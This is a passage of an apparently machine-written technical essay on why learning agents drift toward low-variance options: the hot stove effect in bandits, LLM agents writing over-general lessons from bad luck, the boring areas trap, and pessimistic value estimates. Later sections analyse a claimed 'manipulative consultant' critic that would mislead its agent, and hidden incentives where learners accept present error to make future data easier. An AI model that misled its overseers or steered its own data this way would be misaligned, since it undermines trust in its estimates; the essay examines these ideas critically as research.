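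More learners end up with negative beliefs than positive ones, but the average remains at 0 because the negative beliefs are milder. With a payoff variance of 5, a learner that stopped after three samples gives its data a weight of 0.375 and stays close to the prior. A learner with twelve samples gives its data a weight of 0.71, so its belief can move further from the prior.

The choice between such an option and a riskless 0 depends only on the sign of the learner's belief, so correcting the average doesn't fix the choice. If the option is truly worth 0, the Bayesian learner's belief always has the same sign as the plain average, so it also picks the riskless option 58.5% of the time.

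### What happens after many rounds

Denrell's learner has two periods, while a bandit agent chooses repeatedly. Haupt and Narayanan proved how far the bias can go for ε-greedy. Their theorem requires the exploration rate ε to fall to zero over the rounds, but the sum of all its values must be infinite. A rate of 1/t in round t qualifies because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, whereas 1/t² does not because its sum is about 1.64. The infinite sum ensures that the agent never stops testing any option, which it must do to find the best one when the means differ.

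According to the theorem, the probability of choosing a riskless option tends to 1 if none of the other options has a higher mean and their payoffs all have continuous, symmetric distributions. This is true even if the variable options have the same mean as the riskless one. The result also holds for the coin-flip option that pays +1 or −1.

The proof tracks X, the sum of all rewards the agent has received from the risky option. Since the safe option's reward is 0, the risky option has the better average exactly when X is positive. In that case, the agent picks the risky option with probability 1 − ε/2, so X changes in nearly every round. When X is negative, the agent picks the risky option with probability only ε/2, so X rarely changes. For example, if ε = 1/t, where t is the round number, the chance that X changes in round 1,000 is about 1 in 2,000.

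X is therefore a random walk that moves fast above zero and slowly below it. Haupt and Narayanan look at the last time it crossed zero, which tends to be longer ago as the rounds go on. If X is positive now, it has taken about one step per round since then without crossing back. A symmetric random walk stays positive for n steps with a probability of about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 steps and 0.56% for 10,000. Staying negative for as many rounds is much more likely, because the walk takes few steps there. The probability that X is above zero therefore falls to zero.

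A similar argument gives approximate figures for a constant ε, which the theorem doesn't cover. The bets are fair, so X averages zero. But a random walk spreads in proportion to the square root of its number of steps, so X gets further from zero on the fast side. To average zero, it must be on the slow side more often, by a factor of √((1 − ε/2)/(ε/2)). In the long run this gives:

| Exploration rate ε | Risky option looks worse | Agent picks the safe option |
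|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 98% |

More exploration weakens the bias, as Denrell and March argued, but it sacrifices reward when the options aren't equally good. An agent with ε = 0.5 picks the worse of two options at least a quarter of the time.

### When the conditions don't hold

Haupt and Narayanan used simulations to test cases their theorem doesn't cover, with 100 independent runs of each setting and ε = 1/t. The agent remained risk averse when the risky payoffs were skewed instead of symmetric, and when the shared mean was 0.5 instead of 0. When the safest option also varied a little, the agent still preferred the lower-variance options but no longer chose the safest almost every time, which may be because a slightly variable option can also have a bad start.

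The theorem concerns the limit, in which ε-greedy does find a strictly better option, but this can take extremely long. In one simulation, the safe option gave a reward of 0, the risky option gave a random reward between −1 and 1.2 with a mean of 0.1, and a third option always gave −1. The bias against the risky option persisted for a long time, even though its mean reward was the highest of the three.

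The exploration rate explains the delay. With three options and ε = 1/t, random exploration gives each option only about 5 tries in the first million rounds. Suppose the first four tries of the risky option average −0.3, for a total of −1.2. At a gain of 0.1 per try, it takes at least 12 more tries on average to bring the total back to zero. Exploration would need more than 10¹⁵ rounds to supply them. For any practical purpose, an agent with this schedule and a bad start has abandoned the better option. (Haupt and Narayanan's own concern is with lending and recommendation systems.)

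### Repairs and their limits

Haupt and Narayanan first propose dividing each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that option. With ε = 0.1, a reward from the risky option is multiplied by 1.03 if that option was the favourite and by 4.47 if it wasn't. X then takes one nineteenth as many steps below zero as above it, but each step is √19 times as long. The two effects cancel, so X spreads equally fast on both sides, and the agent picks each option half the time.

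This repair requires much more exploration than a rate of 1/t provides. The proof sets the exploration rate ε to t^(−1/2+κ), with κ between 0 and 1/2, so ε falls more slowly than 1/√t. (The printed theorem omits the minus sign, which appears elsewhere in the paper.) The simulations used t^(−0.49), which adds up to about 214 rounds of exploration over 10,000 rounds, compared with about 10 for 1/t. The repair failed at the 1/t rate, and also when there was a third option that always gave a reward of −1.

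Dividing by the full probability instead of its square root is the standard way to make the estimates unbiased, but in simulations it made the agent risk-seeking. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers become 1.05 and 20, so each step below zero is 19 times as long as a step above it. X now spreads faster below zero, so the argument behind the table applies in reverse, and the agent picks the risky option about 78% of the time. As with Bayesian learners, an estimate that is right on average can be on one side of the truth much more often than on the other.

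The second repair is an optimism bonus. In round t, the agent adds ρ√(log t / N) to each option's average, where N is the number of times it has tried the option and ρ sets the size of the bonus. In round 1,000 with ρ = 2, a variable option with 5 tries gets a bonus of 2.35, and a safe option with 995 tries gets 0.17. If the variable option's average is −1 and the safe option's is 0, their scores are 1.35 and 0.17, so the agent tries the variable option again.

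Haupt and Narayanan show that an optimism bonus makes the agent risk-neutral with any number of equally good options if ρ is large enough. In their simulations, ρ = 2 worked, but the bonus was too weak at ρ = 0.02. The bonus is more general than reweighting because it doesn't require the means to be zero or limit the number of options. It sends the agent back to neglected options, whereas reweighting only changes how the agent uses the data it gets.

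### Language models that write lessons from bad luck

Many LLM agents (large language models that act through tools) write short lessons after each run and read them before the next, and they may not keep a numerical average. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson against repeating it, and may then stop collecting the evidence that would correct the lesson.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested the first part of this process on 11 models in 256 small worlds. Each world had a recurring office or computing task and two tools that cost the same. In a log of 180 to 365 earlier runs per tool, one tool had succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published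 method for giving agents a memory. A new session of the same model then saw the full log, the previous result and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first.

When the models had a lesson written from a chance failure of the better tool, they picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. They did so in only 0.4% of cases when they had an irrelevant note instead, and equally rarely with a lesson written from a success. The failure should hardly have affected their choice. In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%.

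Some of these choices are defensible. In half of the worlds, the log didn't include the information that failures were independent one-off events, so one could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken, though the lesson gave no new evidence of this. The lesson raised the rate by about 18 percentage points in those worlds, compared with only about 4 points in the worlds where the log included that information.

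Lucky successes had no matching effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions for writing the lesson may explain the difference, because after a failed run the model is asked why it failed and how to prevent this, which presupposes a mistake. He tried two changes. One told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, which lowered the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures and allowed the model to recommend no change, which lowered it to 3.1%.

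The results varied widely between models. Six of them showed a clear effect, and these are their rates of choosing the worse tool after the better one had failed:

| Model | Lesson from the failure | Lesson from a single instruction | Lesson judging the decision | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
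| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these conditions. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small rises of about 5 and 3 points. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they read them. In three of the lessons Nakayashiki prints, the writer had recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and the reader applied this advice to the first choice of the next run.

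The experiment shows that bad luck can make an LLM agent abandon a good option, but it doesn't show a bias toward predictability, because the better tool was also the less variable one. Its 84% success rate gives an outcome variance of 0.13, compared with 0.24 for the other tool's 60% rate, so the models that switched moved to the more variable option. The experiment also didn't follow an agent over many runs to see whether it returned to the better tool.

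*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose own instructions kept it from gathering more evidence. Agents in the study repeatedly played text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one game, the player combines ingredients into gems of increasing value. An agent running on Claude Opus 5, with a method called EvoTest that rewrites its instructions between attempts, fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. By the fifth attempt, its instructions told it never to fuse second- or third-tier gems, including in combinations it had never tried, at least one of which would have worked. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83, out of a possible 791.

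The games are deterministic, so jade with opal will always give slag, and that failure wasn't bad luck. The agent's mistake was to generalise from one failure to options it hadn't tested. As in the hot stove effect, an agent that follows the rule can't discover that the rule is wrong. Li and colleagues found that keeping the full record of past games worked better than five other methods when the model was Kimi K3, and they suggest linking each rule to the evidence behind it. With Claude Opus 5, however, EvoTest had higher peak and average scores than the full record, so the single case doesn't show that written rules are generally worse.

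### How language models sample when they choose for themselves

The hot stove effect also depends on how readily an agent returns to options it knows little about. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) compared how five frontier models and standard statistical methods chose batches of simulated experiments, such as tests of protein variants or reaction conditions, on seven datasets. The frontier models overreacted to new results, and they picked low-uncertainty candidates more often than the statistical methods did.

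Exploration came up in 92% of the models' reasoning traces, but the models mostly selected candidates close to those already in their history. Removing the history from the prompt restored exploration, while a tool that supplied uncertainty estimates helped only partly. "Uncertainty" here means lack of knowledge about a candidate, not variation in its results, so the study doesn't show that the models avoid variable outcomes. But overreacting to results and staying close to familiar candidates would both strengthen a hot stove effect.

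In an earlier experiment, language models took more risk than they should have. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash 100 rounds of choices between two options. In one task, the safe option paid 0, and the risky one paid +1 with 90% probability and −10 otherwise, for a mean of −0.1. The models chose the risky option 74 to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received its history, compared with 71% for people.

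When the risky option usually paid −1 and occasionally paid +10, for a mean of +0.1, the models chose it only 14 to 49% of the time, so they didn't have a general taste for risk. In both tasks they mostly seem to have picked whichever option had paid more in the previous round. An agent that always did this would choose the risky option 90% of the time in the first task and 10% in the second. Rare events, good or bad, therefore had little influence on the models' choices.

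A hot stove effect could not have arisen in this experiment, because after every round the models also saw what the other option would have paid. They avoided the risky option right after a loss of 10, but they had largely returned to it by the second round after the loss, usually after seeing that it would have paid +1. If they had seen only the payoffs of their own choices, they would have seen only 0s while they chose the safe option, and could not have learned from them that the risky option was paying again.

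## How value learning gets stuck in low-variance regions

A fixed step size keeps an agent's estimates fluctuating, so they can move away from the correct values even after reaching them. Many practical agents use a fixed step size anyway because it lets them adapt when the environment changes.

### The boring areas trap

Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, described one way an agent can get stuck in a low-variance region. Suppose an agent has a good option with highly variable rewards and a worse option with steady ones. A run of bad rewards pulls its estimate for the good option below its estimate for the steady one, and the agent switches. It now sees only the steady option's rewards, so its low estimate for the good option doesn't change. The agent goes back only if its estimate for the steady option falls below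 that low estimate, which Vivanti and colleagues call a complementary error. These errors are rarer the less the steady option's rewards vary, and they can't happen if the rewards never vary.

They named this the boring areas trap. Their examples of dull behaviour include a car that turns in circles and a game player that ends the game whenever it can. The cause is the same lack of data as in the hot stove effect, but the outcome can be worse. An ε-greedy learner that averages its rewards eventually finds a strictly better option, whereas a learner with a fixed step size and decaying exploration can start with the better option and abandon it.

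If the agent never explores, returning to an abandoned option also gets harder each time. The agent updates only the option with the higher estimate and switches when that estimate drops below the other one. The estimate it leaves behind is then the lowest so far, so the lower of the two estimates never rises, and the agent switches back only if the other estimate drops even lower.

### The broken-armed bandit

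Vivanti and colleagues tested the trap on a bandit with two arms. One arm always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives rewards with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5. They ran 100 Q-learning agents with a step size α of 0.05, a discount factor γ of 0.95, and exploration that decreased over time. The agents all started with correct estimates, so they began on the better arm, but every one eventually switched to the zero-reward arm and stayed there.

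The printed settings can't produce this result, though. With γ = 0.95, the better arm's estimate includes future rewards, so it fluctuates around 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The dull arm's estimate decays toward 0 while the learner uses it, so any lead it gains is temporary. The learner would be trapped permanently only if the better arm's estimate fell from 20 to below 0, a drop of 11 standard deviations.

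The result does fit a learner with γ = 0, which estimates only the next reward. Its estimate for the better arm fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.40. A drop below 0 requires an error of more than 2.5 standard deviations, which is unlikely at any given moment but almost certain over a long run.

A second experiment followed a single learner, and its settings do match its result. The rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5 for the dull arm and 7 for the better arm, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and no exploration. The learner fell into the trap at episode 40 and got out at episode 320. With these settings, the better arm's estimate fluctuates around 10 with a standard deviation of 5, so it falls below 0 fairly often. A single reward typically moves the estimate by about 0.7, so the last bad reward leaves it a few tenths below the dull arm's estimate.

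The dull arm's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.35, so an ordinary fluctuation can cover that distance. If the dull arm's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same distance would be about 10 standard deviations, and in practice the learner would never return.

Vivanti and colleagues also ran 50 learners for 10,000 episodes at each of many combinations of the two standard deviations. All the learners finished on the better arm when the two arms were about equally noisy, but most finished on the dull arm when it was much less noisy. Since the learners coped with two noisy arms, their failures came from the difference in noise rather than from variance alone.

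### Step size and starting values

A smaller step size averages over more rewards, which makes large drops in the estimate much rarer. The table shows this effect for the bandit with the broken arm and a learner with γ = 0 and no exploration. The last column gives the approximate average number of pulls before the better arm's estimate first falls below 0.

| Step size α | Standard deviation of the estimate | Dip needed, in standard deviations | Pulls before the trap |
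|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 800 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 140,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 600 million |

Cutting the step size from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the trap almost irrelevant in this example, but the learner then takes about five times as long to adjust to a change. The table's values also depend on the gap between the arms. If the better arm had a mean of 0.2 instead of 1, the required dip would be only 1.1 standard deviations even with a step size of 0.01.

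An agent can also be in the trap from the start. If its initial estimates are random, the dull option looks better in about half of the states that offer such a choice. With ten such states, the chance that the dull option looks worse in all of them is 1 in 1,024. Vivanti and colleagues suggest that this may explain why training is so sensitive to its starting values. That explanation holds only if the agent explores too little to correct its initial estimates, and most training begins with heavy exploration in order to correct them.

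### Adding noise to the rewards

Vivanti and colleagues propose fixing this by adding noise to the rewards of the low-variance option. They took the idea from psychology experiments by Gureckis and Love, in which a little noise in the rewards improved people's choices but a lot made them worse.

Their method first sorts the learner's updates into groups by size and measures the standard deviation S of the rewards in each group. It then adds random noise to later rewards, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

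√(S_max² − S²)

where S_max is the largest standard deviation in any group. Because variances add, every group ends up with a total standard deviation of S_max. Ideally, the broken arm's rewards would become as noisy as the better arm's, and its estimate would fluctuate just as much. With this method, most of the 100 learners were on the better arm at the end, and their share was still slowly rising.

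The added noise makes the low-variance arm about as easy to leave as the better one, so the difference in means determines where the learner spends its time. The noise doesn't make any estimate more accurate. Random exploration addresses the estimation error more directly, because it supplies new data about the abandoned option.

Sorting by update size is also crude. A reward from the noisy arm that is near its mean produces a small update, so the method adds noise to the reward as if it came from a quiet arm. The method also needs an initial period in which the agent visits many different situations, and it assumes that the environment doesn't change afterwards.

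The only test outside bandits used AirSim, a driving simulator. Starting with weights from another environment, a neural network learned to steer a car through a suburb using camera images, over 2,500 games and about nine hours. After the method switched on at game 1,000, the car drove for longer than with ordinary training. Adding the same amount of noise to every reward made its drives shorter.

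This is weak evidence for the trap. Vivanti and colleagues appear to have trained only one network per condition, even though they argue that results vary a lot between runs. They measured the longest drive in the last 20 games, which depends heavily on luck. They also didn't check whether the ordinary agent spent its time in low-variance situations, so the noise might have helped for some other reason.

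In *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, Vivanti (2021) repeated the bandit and driving experiments and renamed the problem the "boring policy trap". Vivanti added the argument that any agent choosing between whole policies faces a kind of bandit problem, even if its task has many states. The paper also introduced a noise scheme in which several networks predict each reward and the agent adds noise when their error is below the recent median. As printed, the formula sets the size of the noise to the prediction error. For an arm that always gives a reward of 0, the error would fall to zero, so the scheme would add no noise in the case where the trap is permanent.

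### Why a random process lingers where the noise is low

The trap is an example of a more general pattern, in which a point that moves at random spends more time where its steps are shorter. The point is equally likely to move left or right, and its typical step length σ depends on where it is. It needs about (w/σ)² steps to cross a stretch of width w. If two neighboring stretches are equally wide but the steps in one are half as long, the point takes four times as long to cross that one. It is equally likely to enter either stretch from the boundary between them, so it spends four times as much time in the one with shorter steps.

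The same result follows from the equation for the density p of many such points:

∂p/∂t = ½ ∂²(σ²p)/∂x²

If the points can't leave the range, their density p stops changing when σ²p is the same everywhere, so p is proportional to 1/σ². *Stochastic search with space-dependent diffusivity* (2026) gives this as a standard result. For example, if σ is 1 in one half of the range and 0.1 in the other, a point spends 99% of its time in the half where σ is 0.1. Where σ is zero, a point stops moving. *Mass fluctuations and diffusion in time-dependent random environments* (2012) finds that mass accumulates where σ vanishes. The broken arm is such a place because its reward is constant.

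The rule requires each step's length to depend on where the step starts. Physicists sometimes use other conventions. If the length depends on where the step ends, the density is uniform, but *Monte Carlo Approaches for Simulating a Particle at a Diffusivity Interface* (2012) shows that particles favour low-noise regions under every other convention in the usual family. A learning agent picks its action using its current estimates and only then receives a random reward, so the length of its step depends on where the step starts.

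The range also has to be limited. The ε-greedy learner's running total of rewards had no limits, and with ε = 0.1 the learner spent 81% of its time on the slow side. With fixed, equally distant limits, it would spend 95% of its time there.

New rewards pull a learner's estimate of the chosen option toward that option's true mean, so the estimate doesn't move purely at random. The 1/σ² rule therefore gives the tendency but not the exact share of time spent in each region. In the boring areas trap, the learner can spend far more time in the low-variance region than the rule implies, because the wait for its estimate to dip low enough to make it leave grows exponentially as the noise falls.

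Physicists have applied a related idea to robot swarms and other driven systems, where "rattling" measures how violently a system moves around in a given state. According to Georgia Tech's *Rattling Physics with New Math*, the idea was too vague to test broadly until Dana Randall and Jacob Calvert worked out how rattling relates to the time a system spends in a state. Their theory also identifies the classes of systems in which rattling explains self-organisation, and these don't include every noisy system.

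### Does training drift toward quiet policies?

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step adjusts the parameters using a small random batch of data, so the step is noisy, and the amount of noise depends on the current parameters. If the pattern above carries over, training should drift toward parameters where the noise is low.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, showed that learning can also get stuck in low-variance regions in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, then for most common types of unit their gradient is zero on every batch, so the weights stay at zero and the gradient has no noise. Near zero, the gradient noise grows in proportion to the weights' distance from zero.

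A number that is multiplied at each step by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, behaves similarly. It grows by 5% per step on average, but one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so after 100 steps it has typically shrunk to 0.5% of its starting value. For a single parameter, Chen and colleagues prove that SGD, approximated as a continuous process, is attracted to zero if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

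where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero and D″(0) measures how fast the noise grows away from it. A negative L″(0) means that zero is a local maximum of the loss, which ordinary gradient descent would leave. But if L″(0) is −1 and D″(0) is 3, the sum is 0.5, and SGD settles there anyway. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so larger steps and smaller batches strengthen the attraction. In real networks, Chen and colleagues observed units that vanished or became copies of one another.

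*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (Wei and Schwab, 2019) shows that when many parameter settings have equally low loss, SGD on average moves toward those where the loss is less sharply curved. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) lists several experiments in which larger noise led to flatter solutions. Gradient noise near a minimum tends to be lower where the loss is flatter, so SGD often ends up where there is less noise. But no simple formula describes where SGD ends up in general. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) notes that earlier mathematical solutions relied on simplified noise, such as noise that is the same for all parameters.

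No one appears to have shown a similar drift toward dull policies in reinforcement learning. There is also reason to doubt it would occur, because low gradient noise is not the same as low outcome variance. In the earlier choice between a safe 0 and a risky +1 or −1, suppose the agent picks the risky option with probability p. REINFORCE, a basic method for training policies directly, makes each chosen action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

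If θ is the log-odds of picking the risky option, the method changes θ by the step size times (1 − p)r after a risky choice. After a safe choice it changes nothing, because the reward was 0. The changes average zero, and ignoring the step size, their variance is p(1 − p)², which is about 0.0098 when p is 0.01 and 0.0001 when p is 0.99. The updates vary much less when the agent nearly always picks the risky option, so by the 1/σ² rule it should linger there. If both options paid 5 more, the variance would be about 0.26 when p is 0.01 and 0.25 when p is 0.99, and the preference would nearly vanish. So the noise in the updates can favour either option, or neither, depending on details unrelated to which option has the less variable reward.

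The closest thing to a test in reinforcement learning is Han and Yang's (2026) *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*. They calculated how noisy the updates are for agents that control simple physical systems. In their simplest case, with a nearly deterministic policy, the noise-to-signal ratio is proportional to σ₀²/σ², where σ₀ is the spread of starting states and σ is the randomness in the agent's actions. The best policy in these systems has no randomness, so the ratio can grow without limit as the agent approaches it.

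In Han and Yang's experiments, gradient descent with exact gradients came close to the best policy, while SGD often failed to converge. Noise kept the SGD agents away from the policies with the most predictable actions. Han and Yang didn't look for a drift toward low-variance environments, and their results show none.

### Does the critic steer the agent?

In many agents, a neural network called the critic estimates values, and training reduces its prediction error. Vivanti and colleagues also make the stronger claim that such a critic may give false estimates that send the agent to low-variance regions, where the critic's predictions will be more accurate. They call it a "manipulative consultant" and compare it to an investment adviser who is paid for accurate forecasts and therefore recommends safe, low-return investments.

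The error is indeed lower in low-variance regions. Vivanti shows that a fully trained critic's average squared error equals the variance of the reward if only the rewards are random. This variance is 2.5² = 6.25 on the noisy arm and 0 on the broken arm. A critic that falsely estimated the noisy arm's value at −0.1 would therefore cut its average error from 6.25 to 0 once the agent switched to the broken arm. This reduction is a real incentive only if training pushes the critic toward that false estimate.

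Standard training doesn't. Let w be the critic's parameters, p(x) the share of the data that comes from situation x, and e(x)² the average squared error there. The average error is the sum of p(x)e(x)² over all situations. If a change in w also changes what the agent does, the full derivative has two parts:

Σ p(x) · d[e(x)²]/dw + Σ e(x)² · dp(x)/dw

The first part covers how the change affects errors on the data the agent already has, and the second covers how the change affects which data the agent will collect. The manipulation would have to come from the second part, but standard training calculates only the first because it treats the data as fixed.

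In the bandit, suppose the critic's estimate for the noisy arm is 1, which is correct. Each reward r then changes the estimate in proportion to r − 1, which averages zero, so the estimate doesn't tend to fall. If the estimate is −0.1, rewards from the noisy arm raise it back toward 1 on average.

*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) confirms that most such agents use separate gradients to train the critic and the actor, which is the part that chooses actions. Some methods do pass a gradient from the critic's value estimate to the actor, so that the actor learns to choose actions with high estimated values. The manipulation would instead require passing the actor a gradient of the critic's error.

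Vivanti and colleagues' demonstration doesn't test their claim either. They found smaller updates for learners on the dull arm of their bandit. But the learners had no neural network and, as Vivanti and colleagues acknowledge, the measured loss had no effect on the policy.

A critic with no incentive to mislead the agent can still come to favour low-variance regions, through the same self-confirming loop as in the boring areas trap. Once the agent is in the trap, the critic's error falls because all the new data are easy to predict. This would explain why the critic's loss keeps improving while the agent's score doesn't, a pattern that Vivanti and colleagues report as common. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the critic plenty of data about the noisy option. That would end a self-confirming loop, but if the critic had an incentive to mislead, its estimate of the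 option's value would stay too low.

### Training methods that can create the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested a similar incentive directly. The learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 on the next round. A learner could therefore accept a larger error now to make its next task easier, but learners trained with ordinary SGD almost never did.

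The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the false prediction. The gradient doesn't account for how a prediction affects later data, but selection between learners does, because learners with easier data have lower errors and survive. The same could happen to critics if engineers chose between training runs by the critic's loss instead of the agent's reward, since they would favour agents that had settled in low-variance regions.

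Another of their tests shows how correlated data can mislead a learner without any selection. In each round, an agent can cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The agent used Q-learning with γ = 0, so it should have ignored the next round and defected. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Repeated cooperation yields 0 per round and repeated defection yields −0.5, so the learner credited each action with the effects of the action before it.

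Many agents use one network for the actor and the critic, with shared early layers. The gradient of the critic's error then changes the policy, because it alters parameters that the actor also uses. This gradient does not include the policy's effect on future data, so it does not specifically push the agent toward low-variance regions. However, the critic's updates are noisier where rewards are noisier, and they may disturb the policy more in those regions. It is an open question whether this makes agents leave them.

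Zheng and colleagues built a version in which the critic's update does account for the actor's response. They treat training as a game in which a leader anticipates how a follower will react. When the critic leads, its gradient includes the effect of the actor's reaction on the critic's own error. They tested this only in agents that learn from a store of past experience. There the actor's reaction changes the actions that enter the critic's targets, but not the states in the store, so steering the agent toward lower-variance regions still doesn't reduce the critic's error. In their experiments, agents always did better when the actor led than when the critic did.

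The incentive is real when the policy's own reward includes the accuracy of a model. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train a policy together with a model of the environment, both on the same objective. The policy practises on transitions that the model generates and, apart from a constant, receives for each one

(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q)

where r is the task reward, q is the probability that the model gives to the transition, and p is its true probability. The agent doesn't know p, so a second network learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones and estimates the ratio. The policy loses reward where the model generates unrealistic transitions and can gain by avoiding those places.

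This penalty measures errors in the model, not randomness in the world. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, the penalty is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, even though the toss is unpredictable. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.9, the average penalty is 0.37. A policy trained this way would accept a noisy situation that its model describes correctly and avoid a deterministic one that its model mispredicts.

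Eysenbach and colleagues demonstrated the second case in a grid with obstacles. They forced the model to make the same prediction for every cell in a 3-by-3 block, so it was wrong near the obstacles. With the penalty, the policy avoided the obstacles and reached the goal, but without it, the policy tried to go through a wall. Complicated and noisy situations are probably harder to model, so the penalty may often favour predictable ones anyway.

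Taking the logarithm of the reward could also make the policy cautious. Suppose one option leads with equal probability to a state where the reward is 1 or a state where it is 9 for the rest of the run, and another always leads to a state where it is 5. Both options have a mean reward of 5, but the average logarithm is 1.10 for the gamble and 1.61 for the steady option. With γ close to 1 and an accurate model, the policy would therefore prefer the steady option.

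But the model is trained on the same objective, and the best model for it is optimistic, giving the payment of 9 a probability of about 0.9. After the penalty for this distortion, the gamble scores almost exactly 1.61, so the preference nearly vanishes. An earlier method, VMBPO, omits the logarithm and favours variable returns. In a test with three states, it chose a state with a slightly higher reward where "wind" blew the agent away half the time, and it earned less than the policy that chose the calmer state.

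On simulated robots, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the penalty lowered performance. It discourages the agent from exploring places where its model is still inaccurate. They therefore removed the penalty from the policy's reward in those tasks, which also removed the agent's incentive to stay where the model is accurate.

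## Value estimates that are lowered where uncertainty is high

Designers often lower an agent's value estimates where the agent is uncertain. These pessimistic estimates counteract the optimizer's curse, which makes poorly known options look too good. They also make a familiar state look better than an unfamiliar one of equal value. Whether the agent also prefers predictable, low-variance states depends on what its designer measures as uncertainty.

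### Taking the lower of two estimates

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced clipped double Q-learning, which gives an agent two critics with different random starting weights. The agent stores its experiences and learns from each one in four steps:

1. The actor picks the action a′ that it would take in the new state s′.
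2. Both critics estimate the value of a′.
3. The agent computes the target r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)], using the lower of the two estimates.
4. Both critics move their estimates for the original action toward this target.

The actor then learns to choose actions to which the first critic gives high values.

Suppose a state's true value is q, and the two estimates are independent and normally distributed around q with standard deviation σ. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. Here the average has a mean of q. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the distance averages σ√2 × √(2/π), or 2σ/√π. Subtracting half of that gives

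E[min(Q₁, Q₂)] = q − σ/√π ≈ q − 0.56σ

Suppose two states are both worth 10, but σ is 0.5 for the first and 3 for the second. The lower of the two estimates then averages 9.72 for the first state and 8.31 for the second, so the agent will tend to choose actions that lead to the first. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum favors states with low-variance value estimates. They count this as a benefit because it makes policy updates safer.

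In practice the deduction is smaller, because the critics learn from the same experiences and targets. If their errors have correlation ρ, the deduction is σ√((1 − ρ)/π), or 0.18σ when ρ is 0.9. The actor also learns to choose actions whose values the first critic overestimates, which pushes the estimates back up.

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimates do less harm than overestimates. An agent repeats actions it overrates, and their inflated values spread to earlier states, whereas it avoids actions it underrates. But avoiding an action also keeps the agent from correcting its underestimate, as in the hot stove effect.

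In their experiments, removing only the minimum cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 for a simulated four-legged robot and from 3,305 to 1,837 for a one-legged hopper. For a running "half-cheetah", it raised the return slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* that most benchmark environments are nearly deterministic, so the gains probably came from removing false optimism about actions that the networks misjudged. These results don't show that the agents learned to avoid noise.

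### Learning from a fixed record

Pessimism matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions and can't try actions itself. Offline learning is common where experiments are dangerous or expensive, as in medicine and driving.

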